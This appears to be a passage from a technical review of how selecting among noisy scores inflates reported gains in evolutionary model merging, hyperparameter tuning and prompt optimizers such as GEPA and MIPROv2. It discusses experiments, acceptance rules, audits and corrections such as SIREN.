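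Scores are less inflated when merges are similar, but choosing among them is no easier because they also differ less in true quality. If two merges disagree on a share d of all problems, their true accuracies can differ by at most d, while the standard error of their measured difference on n problems is about √(d/n). Suppose n is 250 and the better merge wins 60% of the problems on which they disagree. At d = 5%, its true lead is 1 point and the standard error is 1.4 points. At d = 0.5%, the lead is 0.1 points and the standard error is 0.45 points. As the search narrows to one region, real differences shrink faster than the noise, so late comparisons depend mostly on luck.

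That luck passes from one generation to the next when the evaluation items stay fixed. A lucky recipe pulls the CMA-ES distribution towards itself, so the next generation contains similar recipes that give nearly the same answers and are lucky on the same problems. The earlier description of CMA-ES, in which a lucky score affects only one update, holds when every evaluation has fresh noise.

### Held-in and held-out results with recycled checkpoints

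In the Japanese experiment, the source models had complementary skills, so there was a lot to gain. In *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them*, Khalifa, Tan and colleagues (2024) merged models that differed less. These were 16 checkpoints from one company's development runs, each with 104 billion parameters. Half came from supervised fine-tuning and tended to write better code, while the other half came from training on preferences and tended to follow instructions better. They used CMA-ES to search for 16 mixing coefficients that add up to one. The fitness was a merge's average score on two benchmarks, which the paper calls held-in because the search selects on them.

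Khalifa and colleagues compared the result with two merges that need no search. One gives all 16 checkpoints equal weight, and the other averages only the best checkpoint for each of the two benchmarks. They tested every merge on two held-out benchmarks, LBPP (programming problems) and MT-Bench (conversations scored out of 10).

| Held-in benchmarks | Merge | Held-in average | LBPP | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
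| Code and instructions | Equal weights | 66.0 | 29.8 | 8.13 |
| | Best per benchmark | 65.8 | 32.3 | 8.38 |
| | Search | 68.0 | 32.3 | 8.07 |
| Code and reasoning | Equal weights | 42.7 | 31.7 | 8.17 |
| | Best per benchmark | 43.2 | 30.4 | 7.88 |
| | Search | 44.4 | 30.4 | 8.27 |
| Knowledge and instructions | Equal weights | 50.9 | 29.2 | 8.19 |
| | Best per benchmark | 51.5 | 31.1 | 8.13 |
| | Search | 52.1 | 31.1 | 8.15 |

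Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the search improved the held-in scores without hurting the others. The table supports this, but it also shows that the improvement didn't extend to the other benchmarks. Compared with averaging the best checkpoint for each benchmark, the search gained an average of 1.3 points on the held-in benchmarks, nothing on LBPP, and 0.03 on MT-Bench.

The search may have found merges that are better only at the held-in tasks, or part of the held-in gain may be luck. The table can't separate these explanations because the held-out benchmarks test different skills. Separating them would require new problems of the same kind as the held-in ones. Suppose each held-in benchmark in the first group has about 500 items, so that the average of the two scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The best of 50 equally good merges would then score about 3 points too high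 if their errors were independent, and about 1 point too high if the errors had a correlation of 0.9. The measured lead of 2 points lies between these values.

Noise also affects what can be learned from the winning recipe. Khalifa and colleagues found that the best merges gave weight to almost every checkpoint, including one that scored zero on the reasoning benchmark, and concluded that seemingly bad checkpoints can contribute to good merges. But the search began from equal weights and tried only 50 merges. With the default population of about 12, that is roughly four generations, which is little time to drive 16 coefficients towards zero. A useless checkpoint could keep weight left over from the start of the search, or keep it because it was part of a merge that scored well for other reasons. Removing a seemingly bad checkpoint from the winning merge and testing again on new problems would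 show whether it contributes.

### Estimating fitness from 20 problems

Scoring 1,000 merges on 1,000 problems takes far more computation than creating them. *MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation for scoring about fiftyfold by testing each merge on only 20 to 100 problems and estimating its results on the rest. Raw accuracy on so few problems would be a very poor guide. At 40% accuracy, the standard error on 20 problems is 11 points. The paper tried 175 merges, and if all were equally good, the top scorer's accuracy would be overestimated by roughly 30 points if the merges' errors were independent, or 9 points if the errors had a correlation of 0.9.

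Their estimate uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare people who sat different tests. It models the chance that model m solves problem i as

1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ·γₘ + βᵢ)),

where γₘ lists the model's abilities, αᵢ describes which abilities the problem needs, and βᵢ is its difficulty. The method proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates αᵢ and βᵢ from the public records of many other models.
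2. The source models answer the full set of problems, which gives their abilities.
3. Each merge answers the small subset. The program assumes that the merge's abilities are a weighted sum of the source models' abilities, and finds the weights that best fit its answers.
4. The program predicts the merge's results on all the other problems and combines them with the observed answers.

If the 20 problems happen to be easy, the difficulty terms correct for that, which removes some of the luck in raw accuracy. In the basic version of the estimate, the 20 answers directly determine only about 1.5% of the fitness, and the predictions make up the rest. Mencattini and colleagues tested the estimate on six merged models and five benchmarks. Its error was consistently lower than that of plain sampling or earlier estimates that don't use the source models' abilities.

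The estimate replaces some random error with systematic error. Merging can damage a model when the changes from different sources conflict, and a weighted sum of abilities doesn't represent such damage well. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the weighted-sum assumption is good enough because only merges that improve on their sources matter. But the search has to use the estimate itself to identify those merges, so it will tend to favour merges whose damage the estimate misses. Testing them again on the same 20 problems would not correct the error.

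*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a thesis by one of the method's developers, reports final accuracies for Japanese mathematics that show the effect of a small selection set. The times are for one consumer graphics card.

| Model | Problems used for fitness | Merges tried | Estimated time | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERGE³ | 20 | 175 | 10 h 15 min | 34% |
| MERGE³ | 30 | 175 | 10 h 30 min | 38% |
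| MERGE³ | 50 | 175 | 12 h 20 min | 38% |
| MERGE³ | 100 | 175 | 21 h | 42% |
| Akiba and colleagues | about 1,000 | 1,000 | 62 days | 49% |

MERGE³ measures final accuracy on GSM8K problems outside the small subset used to compute fitness, so luck on that subset can't inflate it. Enlarging the subset from 20 problems to 100 raised final accuracy by 8 points, which suggests that noise in the fitness led to worse choices among the merges. The evidence is weak because the paper's table gives one accuracy figure for each subset size and no measure of variation between runs.

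The gap between 42% and 49% is harder to interpret. The search that produced the model in the last row used more problems to measure fitness, but it also tried more merges. Akiba and colleagues selected that model on 1,069 of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, and MERGE³ draws its test problems from the same set. About four fifths of the problems behind the 49% would therefore be ones already used to select the model, though in a different translation, so some of its lead may be due to the winner's curse.

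Mencattini and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee, but part of it fails because of the winner's curse. They treat the search as minimising an error. Their first theorem holds. If every candidate's estimated error is within ε of its true error, the lowest estimated error is within ε of the lowest true error. In the second theorem, they assume only that each candidate's estimate is within ε on average over random subsets, and claim that the lowest estimated error is then within ε of the lowest true error on average. The proof in Crisostomi's thesis assumes that the average of the minimum is at least the minimum of the averages. It is actually at most the minimum of the averages, because in every subset the minimum is no higher than any fixed candidate's estimated error.

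A counterexample to the theorem is 1,000 equally good candidates with independent, normally distributed errors in their estimated fitness. If the errors have standard deviation e, their average size, the theorem's ε, is 0.8e. The lowest estimate is on average 3.24e below the truth, or about four times ε. The theorem therefore can't justify trusting the winner's estimated fitness, though the measured accuracies don't depend on it.

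### Merged models on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards add another round of selection, in which many people select models using the same test items. In 2024, Akiba and colleagues described the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, as dominated by merged models, and in 2025 Mencattini and colleagues put the share at around 30%. One experiment, Automerger, repeatedly merged two random models from the top 20 and submitted the result. Merges that scored well could enter the top 20 and become parents of later merges.

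Repeatedly merging models that score well on a leaderboard is evolution with the leaderboard score as fitness. If two parents happen to do well on the leaderboard's particular test items, their merge is likely to do well on them too. Akiba and colleagues predicted that this process would produce merges that overfit the leaderboard, but they didn't test the prediction. Testing it would require scoring successive generations of merges on new items of the same kind.

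### Overtuning in hyperparameter search

The closest large body of measurements concerns hyperparameters. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* reanalyses seven public collections of tuning runs with validation and test results for every setting. It defines overtuning as the test error of the currently selected setting minus the lowest test error of any setting selected earlier in the run. Relative overtuning is this difference divided by the run's largest improvement over its first or default setting. A value above 1 means that the search ended with a setting worse than its starting point.

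About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible improvement. In about 10%, the final choice was worse on test data than the first or default one. These shares leave out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test result by less than 0.001, because the fraction lost is unstable when the possible improvement is that small. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and over 15% ended with a worse test result than they started with.

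The test results are also noisy, which affects the figures for milder overtuning. Picking the earlier leader with the lowest measured test error means selecting from noisy scores, so overtuning looks somewhat more common than it is. It is safer to measure whether a run ended worse than it began, because that compares two settings that were not chosen for their test results.

The study then models 14,400 runs of 500 random settings each, on ten data sets. Using 5,000 observations instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning, and repeated cross-validation cut them by almost 40% compared with a single validation split. The type of model mattered more, with odds five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a simple linear model. Longer searches were more likely to overtune, but the effect levelled off before the end of the budget.

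### Giving every candidate a different validation set

Most tuning programs score all candidates on the same validation items, because this makes comparisons fairer. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, instead tested drawing a new random split into training and validation data for every candidate. With a single split per candidate that holds out 20% of the data for validation, this reduces the correlation between the errors of different candidates to a fifth of what it is with a shared split.

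Lower correlation has two opposing effects. A poor candidate is more likely to win by luck, because its score moves less closely with its rivals' scores. But good candidates are also less likely to be underrated together. An unlucky validation set shared by all candidates can make a whole region of good settings look bad, whereas with separate sets, at least one setting in that region will probably get a fair or lucky score. According to theory and simulations by Nagler and colleagues, reshuffling helps when many settings are nearly as good as the best and their errors are only weakly correlated. It hurts when the errors are strongly correlated, because a shared set then shifts all scores by about the same amount and leaves the ranking nearly intact.

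Experiments tested reshuffling with four types of model on two-class tabular data. With ROC AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, reshuffling a single split often produced final models about as good as those from five-fold cross-validation, with a fifth of the training runs per candidate. With log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, reshuffling rarely helped and usually did harm on small data sets. Reshuffling made little difference under cross-validation, as the theory predicts, because every observation is already used for validation once.

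The later study of overtuning examined the same runs. Over all settings, reshuffling made overtuning slightly more common. For a single split with ROC AUC, reshuffling lowered the odds of overtuning by about 23% and led to better final choices, but it also widened the gap between the winner's validation and test scores by 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap widened for the same reason as in the merging example: when errors are less correlated, the highest of many scores tends to lie further above its true value.

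### How far these results apply to merging

In theory, reshuffling the problems for each merge makes near-identical merges harder to compare. If two merges' results have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.4 points on the same 250 problems, but 4.5 points on separate sets of 250. Drawing new problems for each generation and giving them to all its merges would keep the comparisons precise and stop a recipe's relatives from repeatedly getting lucky on the same problems. Evans and colleagues did something similar with evolved pipelines. This approach needs a large pool of problems, and the overall winner should still be tested on problems from outside the pool.

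The 10% figure doesn't transfer directly to merging. It comes mostly from small models trained on tabular data, with settings drawn at random or from a grid. A merge has no training run and often only a few coefficients, which leaves less room to fit the selection set. But CMA-ES, unlike random search, adapts to its scores, and merging studies have used as few as 20 problems.

Adding coefficients may make merging more like the flexible models that overtuned most. Akiba and colleagues added irrelevant source models, such as ones for German or medicine, to the three useful ones. Test accuracy was 50.0% with none, between 46.8% and 48.4% with one to four, and 40.8% with eight. The larger search space should still contain merges about as good as before, since the search can give the irrelevant models small coefficients. Either 1,000 trials were too few to find those merges, or the search overfitted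 the selection set, as in Cawley and Talbot's comparison of simple and flexible classifiers. The winners' fitness scores would help distinguish these explanations, because fitness would fall along with test accuracy if the search was too short but hold steady if it had overfitted.

A search is more likely to end below its starting point when there is little to gain. In the Japanese experiment, the searched merge beat the one with standard settings by 17 points on problems the search had never used, several times what luck could explain. When Khalifa and colleagues merged checkpoints from one company's development runs, the search beat equal weights by 1 to 2 points on the benchmarks used for selection. That lead could be mostly luck, so for merges like these equal weights remain a serious alternative until someone compares the two on new problems.

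## Language models that rewrite their own instructions

The merging studies seldom report a winner's fitness alongside its accuracy on new problems of the same kind. Hu and Tang measured both in their October 2026 preprint, for a search that changes only the instruction a language model reads before every task, such as "Classify the question." The model writes new versions of this instruction, and a program keeps a version if it scores better on a small selection set.

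### The loop and its noise

The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. There were three tasks. TREC asks the model to sort questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they seek, Banking77 to sort bank customers' messages into 77 intents, and GSM8K to solve school mathematics problems. Each run started from a one-sentence instruction and repeated this cycle 20 times:

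1. The model reads the current instruction, a description of the task, and four examples that it got wrong.
2. It writes four new versions of the instruction.
3. The program scores each version on the selection set, which contains the same items in every generation.
4. If the best version scores higher than the incumbent, it becomes the new incumbent.

Hu and Tang call the rule in the last step greedy acceptance. The program scores each instruction on each item only once and stores the result, so an instruction that scores high by luck keeps that score for the rest of the run. Hu and Tang estimate the true effect of a change on 600 items that never influenced the search, with a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points.

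As with merged models, the noise in step 4 comes from items on which the old and new instructions produce different results. If the difference between their results has variance v per item, the measured gain on n items has a standard error of √(v/n). In these runs v was between about 0.03 and 0.2, so the standard error was 4 to 11 percentage points with 16 items and 1 to 3 with 256.

The four versions share part of this error because the program compares them all with the same incumbent. If the incumbent happens to do badly on the selection items, all four look better than they are. This shared error accounted for about half of the error variance. It can't change which version ranks first, but it can make a harmful version appear better than the incumbent.

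In runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on held-out items, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, and on TREC at least three quarters of these first rewrites did. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on their incumbent, depending on the model and task. Using a stronger model to propose rewrites changed these shares little.

### Reported and real gains

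Hu and Tang recorded the design and five hypotheses of their main study in a dated plan before running it. The study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight random seeds for each rule and size of selection set. In earlier exploratory runs, the examples of failure given to the model had come from the selection set, so a larger set also made them more varied. The main study took these examples from a separate pool of 256 items, so that the size of the selection set affected only the scoring.

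The table shows the results of greedy acceptance. The real gain is the improvement in held-out accuracy over the first instruction, and the excess is the final instruction's selection score minus its held-out accuracy. Both are in percentage points.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Excess, 16 items | Real gain, 64 items | Excess, 64 items | Real gain, 256 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
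| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 18.5 | 8.0 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 19.8 | 5.4 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 5.3 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | −1.1 | 12.2 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and just missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). Logged selection scores can be misleading. In the Banking77 runs with 16 items, they rose by 12.5 points on average, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change well within the noise.

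Larger selection sets also led to better instructions on TREC. Going from 16 items to 256 raised the real gain by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K the difference was only 1.6 points, with a standard error of 2.2. No version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points on GSM8K, and better measurement can't help a search much when there are few good candidates to find. The larger sets also took sixteen times as many evaluations, so the comparison doesn't show how best to use a fixed number of evaluations.

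Hu and Tang later found 12 TREC questions whose text appeared both in the held-out set and in the pool from which they drew the other items. The overlap affected at most two of the 600 held-out items in any run, and removing all 12 questions did not change the main conclusions.

A one-sentence starting instruction leaves room for large real gains, which can hide the winner's curse. Hu and Tang therefore repeated the loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction from an earlier run. They chose this instruction before any of the new runs, and not for its held-out accuracy. Choosing the instruction with the highest accuracy would have been another selection from noisy scores and would have made later gains look too small.

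With 16 selection items, the measured gain from this stronger start averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the held-out changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the measured gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang planned four seeds and added four more after seeing the first results, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory, but the second set of seeds repeated the pattern of the first.

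### Lock-in

An incumbent's lucky score makes it harder for every later candidate to replace it. The error in a measured gain is the candidate's error minus the incumbent's, so if the incumbent's score is 14 points too high, an equally good candidate with an accurate score appears to be 14 points worse. Hu and Tang call the resulting resistance to change "lock-in."

Suppose that the rest of the error in a comparison has a standard deviation of 8 points and that candidates don't share the incumbent's luck. The chance that one candidate beats the incumbent is then as follows:

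| True effect of the candidate | Incumbent's score is accurate | Incumbent's score is 14 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| +15 points | 97% | 55% |
| +5 points | 73% | 13% |
| −5 points | 27% | 1% |

The lucky score blocks nearly all harmful changes, but also most modest improvements. This can be worthwhile when most proposals are harmful. In practice, the effect is weaker than in the table because a rewrite of a lucky instruction often gives the same answers, so its score benefits from some of the same luck.

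With 16 items, the incumbent's score was inflated by an average of 7.6 points in the first three generations and 13.6 points in generations 11 to 20, after subtracting any advantage the starting instruction had on the same items. With 256 items, the inflation in generations 11 to 20 was 1.7 points.

After the main study, Hu and Tang added an analysis of individual acceptances, which fits this account. They used the normal model and estimates of the proposals' quality from separate pilot runs to predict how much each accepted change would be overrated if the selection items were new.

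| Selection items | First generation, observed | First generation, predicted | Replacing a selected incumbent, observed | Replacing a selected incumbent, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

In the first generation, the items really are new, and the prediction is close on average but off by several points in individual settings. Later changes are overrated by about half the predicted amount. Lock-in would produce this pattern, because a later change's gain is measured against an incumbent score that luck has already inflated. Each later change is therefore overstated by less, but the overstatements add up over the run.

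It is harder to tell whether lock-in makes the loop reject many real improvements. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on held-out items, the share of candidates with a better selection score than the incumbent fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in generations 11 to 20. The share with better held-out accuracy fell only to 16%, so the loop may have been rejecting real improvements. But only 2.3% of late candidates beat the incumbent's held-out accuracy by more than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the estimate, so most of these late improvements may have been noise.

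Drawing a new selection set in each generation removes lock-in. Hu and Tang tried this in one exploratory setting with 64 items and three seeds. The loop made 33 changes, compared with 16 when the set was fixed, and the share of harmful changes rose from 25% to 39%. The real gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4.

This is weak evidence, because there were only three seeds, the difference in harmful shares was not significant, and the runs with new items also had fewer valid candidates per generation. It still counts against assuming that new items in each generation would improve an evolved prompt or merge. Each time the incumbent is rescored, it may score low by chance and be replaced by a worse candidate. The same happens on bit strings, where Antipov and Doerr's algorithm did better when it kept its parent's old score.

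### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If greedy acceptance lets in harmful changes, requiring stronger evidence might keep them out. Hu and Tang compared three stricter rules with greedy acceptance over whole runs.

The first is McNemar's test, a standard significance test that uses only the items answered correctly under exactly one of the two instructions. To pass at the 5% level, the new instruction must win at least five of these items and lose none, or win by a larger margin if it loses any.

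The second, select-then-confirm, splits the selection set in two. It picks the best of the four versions on one half and accepts that version only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.

The third is a calibrated threshold, which uses the shrinkage formula to accept a change only if its expected true effect is positive. Let μ be the average true effect of a proposal, s the spread of those effects and e the standard deviation of the measurement error. With independent errors, the expected effect is positive when the measured gain exceeds −μe²/s². For the 1.5B model on TREC, pilot runs gave μ = −9.4 and s = 7.1 points for later generations. If v is 0.1, the threshold is about 12 points with 16 items and 0.7 with 256. The rule Hu and Tang ran also allowed for error shared by the four versions.

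With 16 selection items, the rules led to these average gains in held-out accuracy:

| Model and task | Greedy | McNemar's test | Select-then-confirm | Calibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

No stricter rule beat greedy acceptance overall. Across the 32 pairs of runs, the calibrated threshold ended 2.1 points lower than greedy acceptance (95% interval for the difference, −4.3 to +0.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower (standard error 1.2). The threshold did worst on GSM8K, where its estimate of the proposals' quality came from a single pilot run. McNemar's test accepted three changes in 640 decisions, while greedy acceptance accepted 69. Accepting so few did no harm on Banking77, where there was little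 to gain, but missed most of the available improvement on TREC.

The stricter rules looked better when Hu and Tang judged single decisions on new items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, and the calibrated threshold did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted changes 8% of the time instead of 44%. About 59% of the changes it accepted were still harmful, a similar share to greedy acceptance.

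Lock-in may explain why this advantage disappeared over whole runs, though Hu and Tang didn't isolate it as the cause. After an early lucky success, greedy acceptance on a reused set already behaves as if it had a high threshold, and a stricter rule raises it further. When a strict rule rejects an improvement early in a run, later improvements also can't build on it, and a test of single decisions doesn't measure that loss.

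### PACE

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about strict acceptance. The method treats each comparison between a new instruction and the incumbent as a series of bets. The program starts with a stake of 1 and goes through the selection items one at a time. The stake grows by half if only the new instruction is right, halves if only the incumbent is right, and otherwise stays the same. The program accepts the change as soon as the stake reaches 20, and rejects it if the items run out first.

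When the new instruction is no better, each bet is at best fair, so the average stake never exceeds 1. Because the stake also can't go below zero, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This bound holds even though the program checks after every item and stops when the result is favourable, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

The bound applies to each candidate separately, so 100 useless candidates could still produce about five false acceptances. It also assumes the candidate was not chosen for its score on the same items. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee breaks if the loop picks the best of four versions before the test or reuses the items in later generations. ZayxShawn's loop proposes one change per round, which avoids the first problem but not the second. The paper therefore treats the effect of reuse as a question for experiments.

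The rule is very hard to satisfy on small selection sets. Seven wins in a row raise the stake to only 1.5⁷, or 17.1, so a change needs at least eight more wins than losses to be accepted. The table gives the smallest lead, as a share of the whole selection set, at which each rule can accept a change.

| Selection items | Greedy | McNemar's test | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 points | 31 points | 50 points |
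| 40 | 2.5 points | 12.5 points | 20 points |
| 256 | 0.4 points | 2 points | 3 points |

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, mainly using 40 items to select changes. In the first experiment, the starting instruction included a deliberately harmful sentence, so removing it was known to bring a large improvement. Over five seeds, greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on 120 held-out items. PACE made only the one useful change. For the 1.5B model, held-out accuracy rose by 57 points under both rules. For the 3B model, it rose by 74 points with PACE and 54 with greedy acceptance, but the greedy runs varied so much that ZayxShawn doesn't claim PACE has a higher average. An ordinary paired test on all 40 items did as well as PACE but lacked its early stopping, which cut evaluations by about 18% relative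 to greedy acceptance.

In the second experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the model sampled its answers at random. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% failed to improve accuracy on the separate set. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. PACE averaged less than one change per run and kept accuracy at its starting level. These figures come from three seeds, and 120 items are too few to reliably distinguish a useless change from one that helps by a point or two.

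Both experiments suit a strict rule because the real improvement was either far above 20 points or absent. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault, worth about 18 points, greedy acceptance recovered all of the loss and PACE recovered 14 points. A true gain of 18 points is about seven net wins in 40 items, just short of the eight PACE needs. According to the paper, the method is unsuitable when gains are small and missing one does more harm than accepting a bad change.

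Hu and Tang's TREC runs were closer to that case, because much of their gain came from several moderate improvements. They ran the published PACE rule only on single decisions. With 16 items, it added 0.02 points per decision, while greedy acceptance lost 0.47. With 128 items, it added 0.43 points and greedy acceptance added 0.50. In exploratory whole runs, they used a related betting test with adjustable stakes. With 16 items, this test accepted no changes on TREC or Banking77. With 64 items on TREC, it gained 16.0 points for the 1.5B model, close to greedy acceptance's 17.8, but did far worse than greedy acceptance for the 7B model.

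The two studies also differ on how much damage greedy acceptance does. Hu and Tang saw a loss on Banking77 in their exploratory runs, but not in the planned ones. Randomness in the answers may explain some of the difference. If the program samples new answers for the incumbent in every round, a lucky score doesn't last, so there is less lock-in to block harmful changes.

### GEPA and MIPROv2

Prompt optimizers run larger searches than this loop, with more candidates per selection item. GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is an evolutionary prompt optimizer that keeps a pool of prompts. In each round, it runs one prompt on a small batch of training tasks. A language model then reads the results, including any error messages, and writes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on the same batch, GEPA scores it on a validation set, which serves as the selection set, and adds it to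 the pool.

GEPA chooses which prompt to revise from those with the top score on at least one validation item, so it doesn't always revise the one with the best average. It drops any prompt that another matches or beats on every item, and favours those that lead on many items. This preserves diversity, but at the end GEPA returns the prompt with the best validation average in the whole pool.

Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat a reinforcement learning method by 6% on average across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs, and beat the optimizer MIPROv2 by more than 10%. They measured accuracy on separate test sets, so the winner's curse on the validation set doesn't inflate those results, but it does inflate the validation score that someone running GEPA sees.

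Hu and Tang measured the size of this effect, using Qwen3.5-4B for the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter model to write the prompts. They also tested MIPROv2, which writes a fixed set of instructions (16 in this case) and then searches among them, using earlier scores to choose which to try next. A call here means scoring one answer. All figures are averages over five seeds, in percentage points.

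| Optimizer and start | Task | Measured gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Measured gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, 1,000 calls | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, 1,000 calls | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, 1,000 calls | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA, 2,250 calls | TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, 2,250 calls | Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
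| GEPA, strong start | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, strong start | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation items, GEPA's measured gain on TREC was 38.8 points, about twice the real gain of 19.2. The runs that started from a strong prompt are more worrying for anyone improving a good prompt, because the validation score rose 25 points on both tasks when the real gain was small. Hu and Tang added the measured gain to their analysis after seeing eight runs with 256 items, but before seeing any with fewer. Their originally planned measure, the final prompt's validation score minus its held-out accuracy, leads to the same conclusion.

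A larger validation set made GEPA's scores far more accurate without producing better prompts. When the number of calls is fixed, a larger set leaves fewer for search. After 2,250 calls, the pool held 91 prompts when the validation set had 16 items, but only nine when it had 256. More candidates made up for noisier scores, as in the earlier example of splitting a fixed budget. The small set isn't necessarily cheaper overall, because it required over ten times as many calls to the model that writes the prompts.

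MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions whatever the size of the validation set, so using a larger set mainly tested whether more accurate scores lead to a better choice. On TREC, the larger set doubled the real gain. The improvement appeared in all five seeds, but the larger set used sixteen times as many evaluations.

With 16 items, scores move in steps of 6.25 points, which makes ties common. In three of the ten 16-item MIPROv2 runs, six to nine candidates tied for the top score, and the optimizer kept the first, which was the starting prompt.

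The normal model predicts how GEPA's overstatement changes with the size of the validation set and the pool, but where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. One reason is that GEPA uses the same validation items to select parents and the final winner, so luck can build up over generations. All these experiments concern instructions for tasks with fixed correct answers. Hu and Tang did not test agents that act over many steps or searches that rewrite code.

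### Auditing the final instruction

The simplest way to get an unbiased estimate is to score the first and last instructions on items the search never used. Hu and Tang tested such audits on 151 runs with 16 selection items, using another 300 held-out items as the reference. In the table, bias is the average error, and typical error is the root-mean-square error of a single run's estimate, both in points.

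| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection set | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection set, with shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 16 items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 64 items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit on 128 items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

An audit on 64 items uses 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search uses. It removes the bias, but a single estimate is still off by about 6 points, nearly as much as the average real gain of 6.2 points in these runs. The errors in the table imply a variance of about 0.17 per item, so reducing the standard error to 2 points would take over 400 items.

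Shrinkage needs no extra items and removes most of the average bias, but this is partly because it corrected too much on TREC and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K, and these errors cancel in the average. The program estimates reliability from differences among the candidates of one generation, which don't reflect the luck that all of them share with the incumbent.

An audit stays unbiased only as long as nobody uses its results for selection. If someone audits ten runs on the same 64 items and publishes the best result, the audit set has become another selection set.

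### SIREN

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more elaborate correction for the case where a search ends with several good candidates. Their method, SIREN, leaves the search and its acceptance rule alone and changes only the final report. It works as follows:

1. The program freezes a shortlist of candidates and scores them all on items that the search has not used.
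2. It splits these items at random into two halves and gives each candidate a weight based on its accuracy on the first half.
3. It uses these weights to average the candidates' accuracies on the second half.
4. It repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results.

Within a split, SIREN uses different items to set the weights and to measure the result. It also calculates a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the selection step. The interval applies to the reporting rule on this particular shortlist and doesn't cover repeating the whole search.

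Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven open models, two search methods and four search budgets. The highest score on the shortlist, which is what researchers usually report, averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average was within 0.2 points of that value.

Most of this difference probably comes from how the reference value is calculated, not from the winner's curse. The reference uses the same weights as SIREN, which are proportional to e raised to the power of each candidate's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. These weights hardly favour the better candidates. If one of six candidates is 10 percentage points more accurate than the other five, it gets 18% of the weight, compared with 17% if all were equal. The reference is therefore close to the average accuracy of the shortlist,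 and the best candidate's true accuracy should be above that.

Another check by Zhang and colleagues supports this reading. They compared each reported score with the accuracy on new data that it was meant to estimate. The average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both methods were right in 165 of 176 cases about whether the search had improved on the default prompt. The conditions were much easier than in Hu and Tang's experiments. The highest score was selected from only six or ten candidates, using more than 1,000 items that the search had not used, whereas GEPA chose among 91 prompts on the same 16 items that had guided its search.

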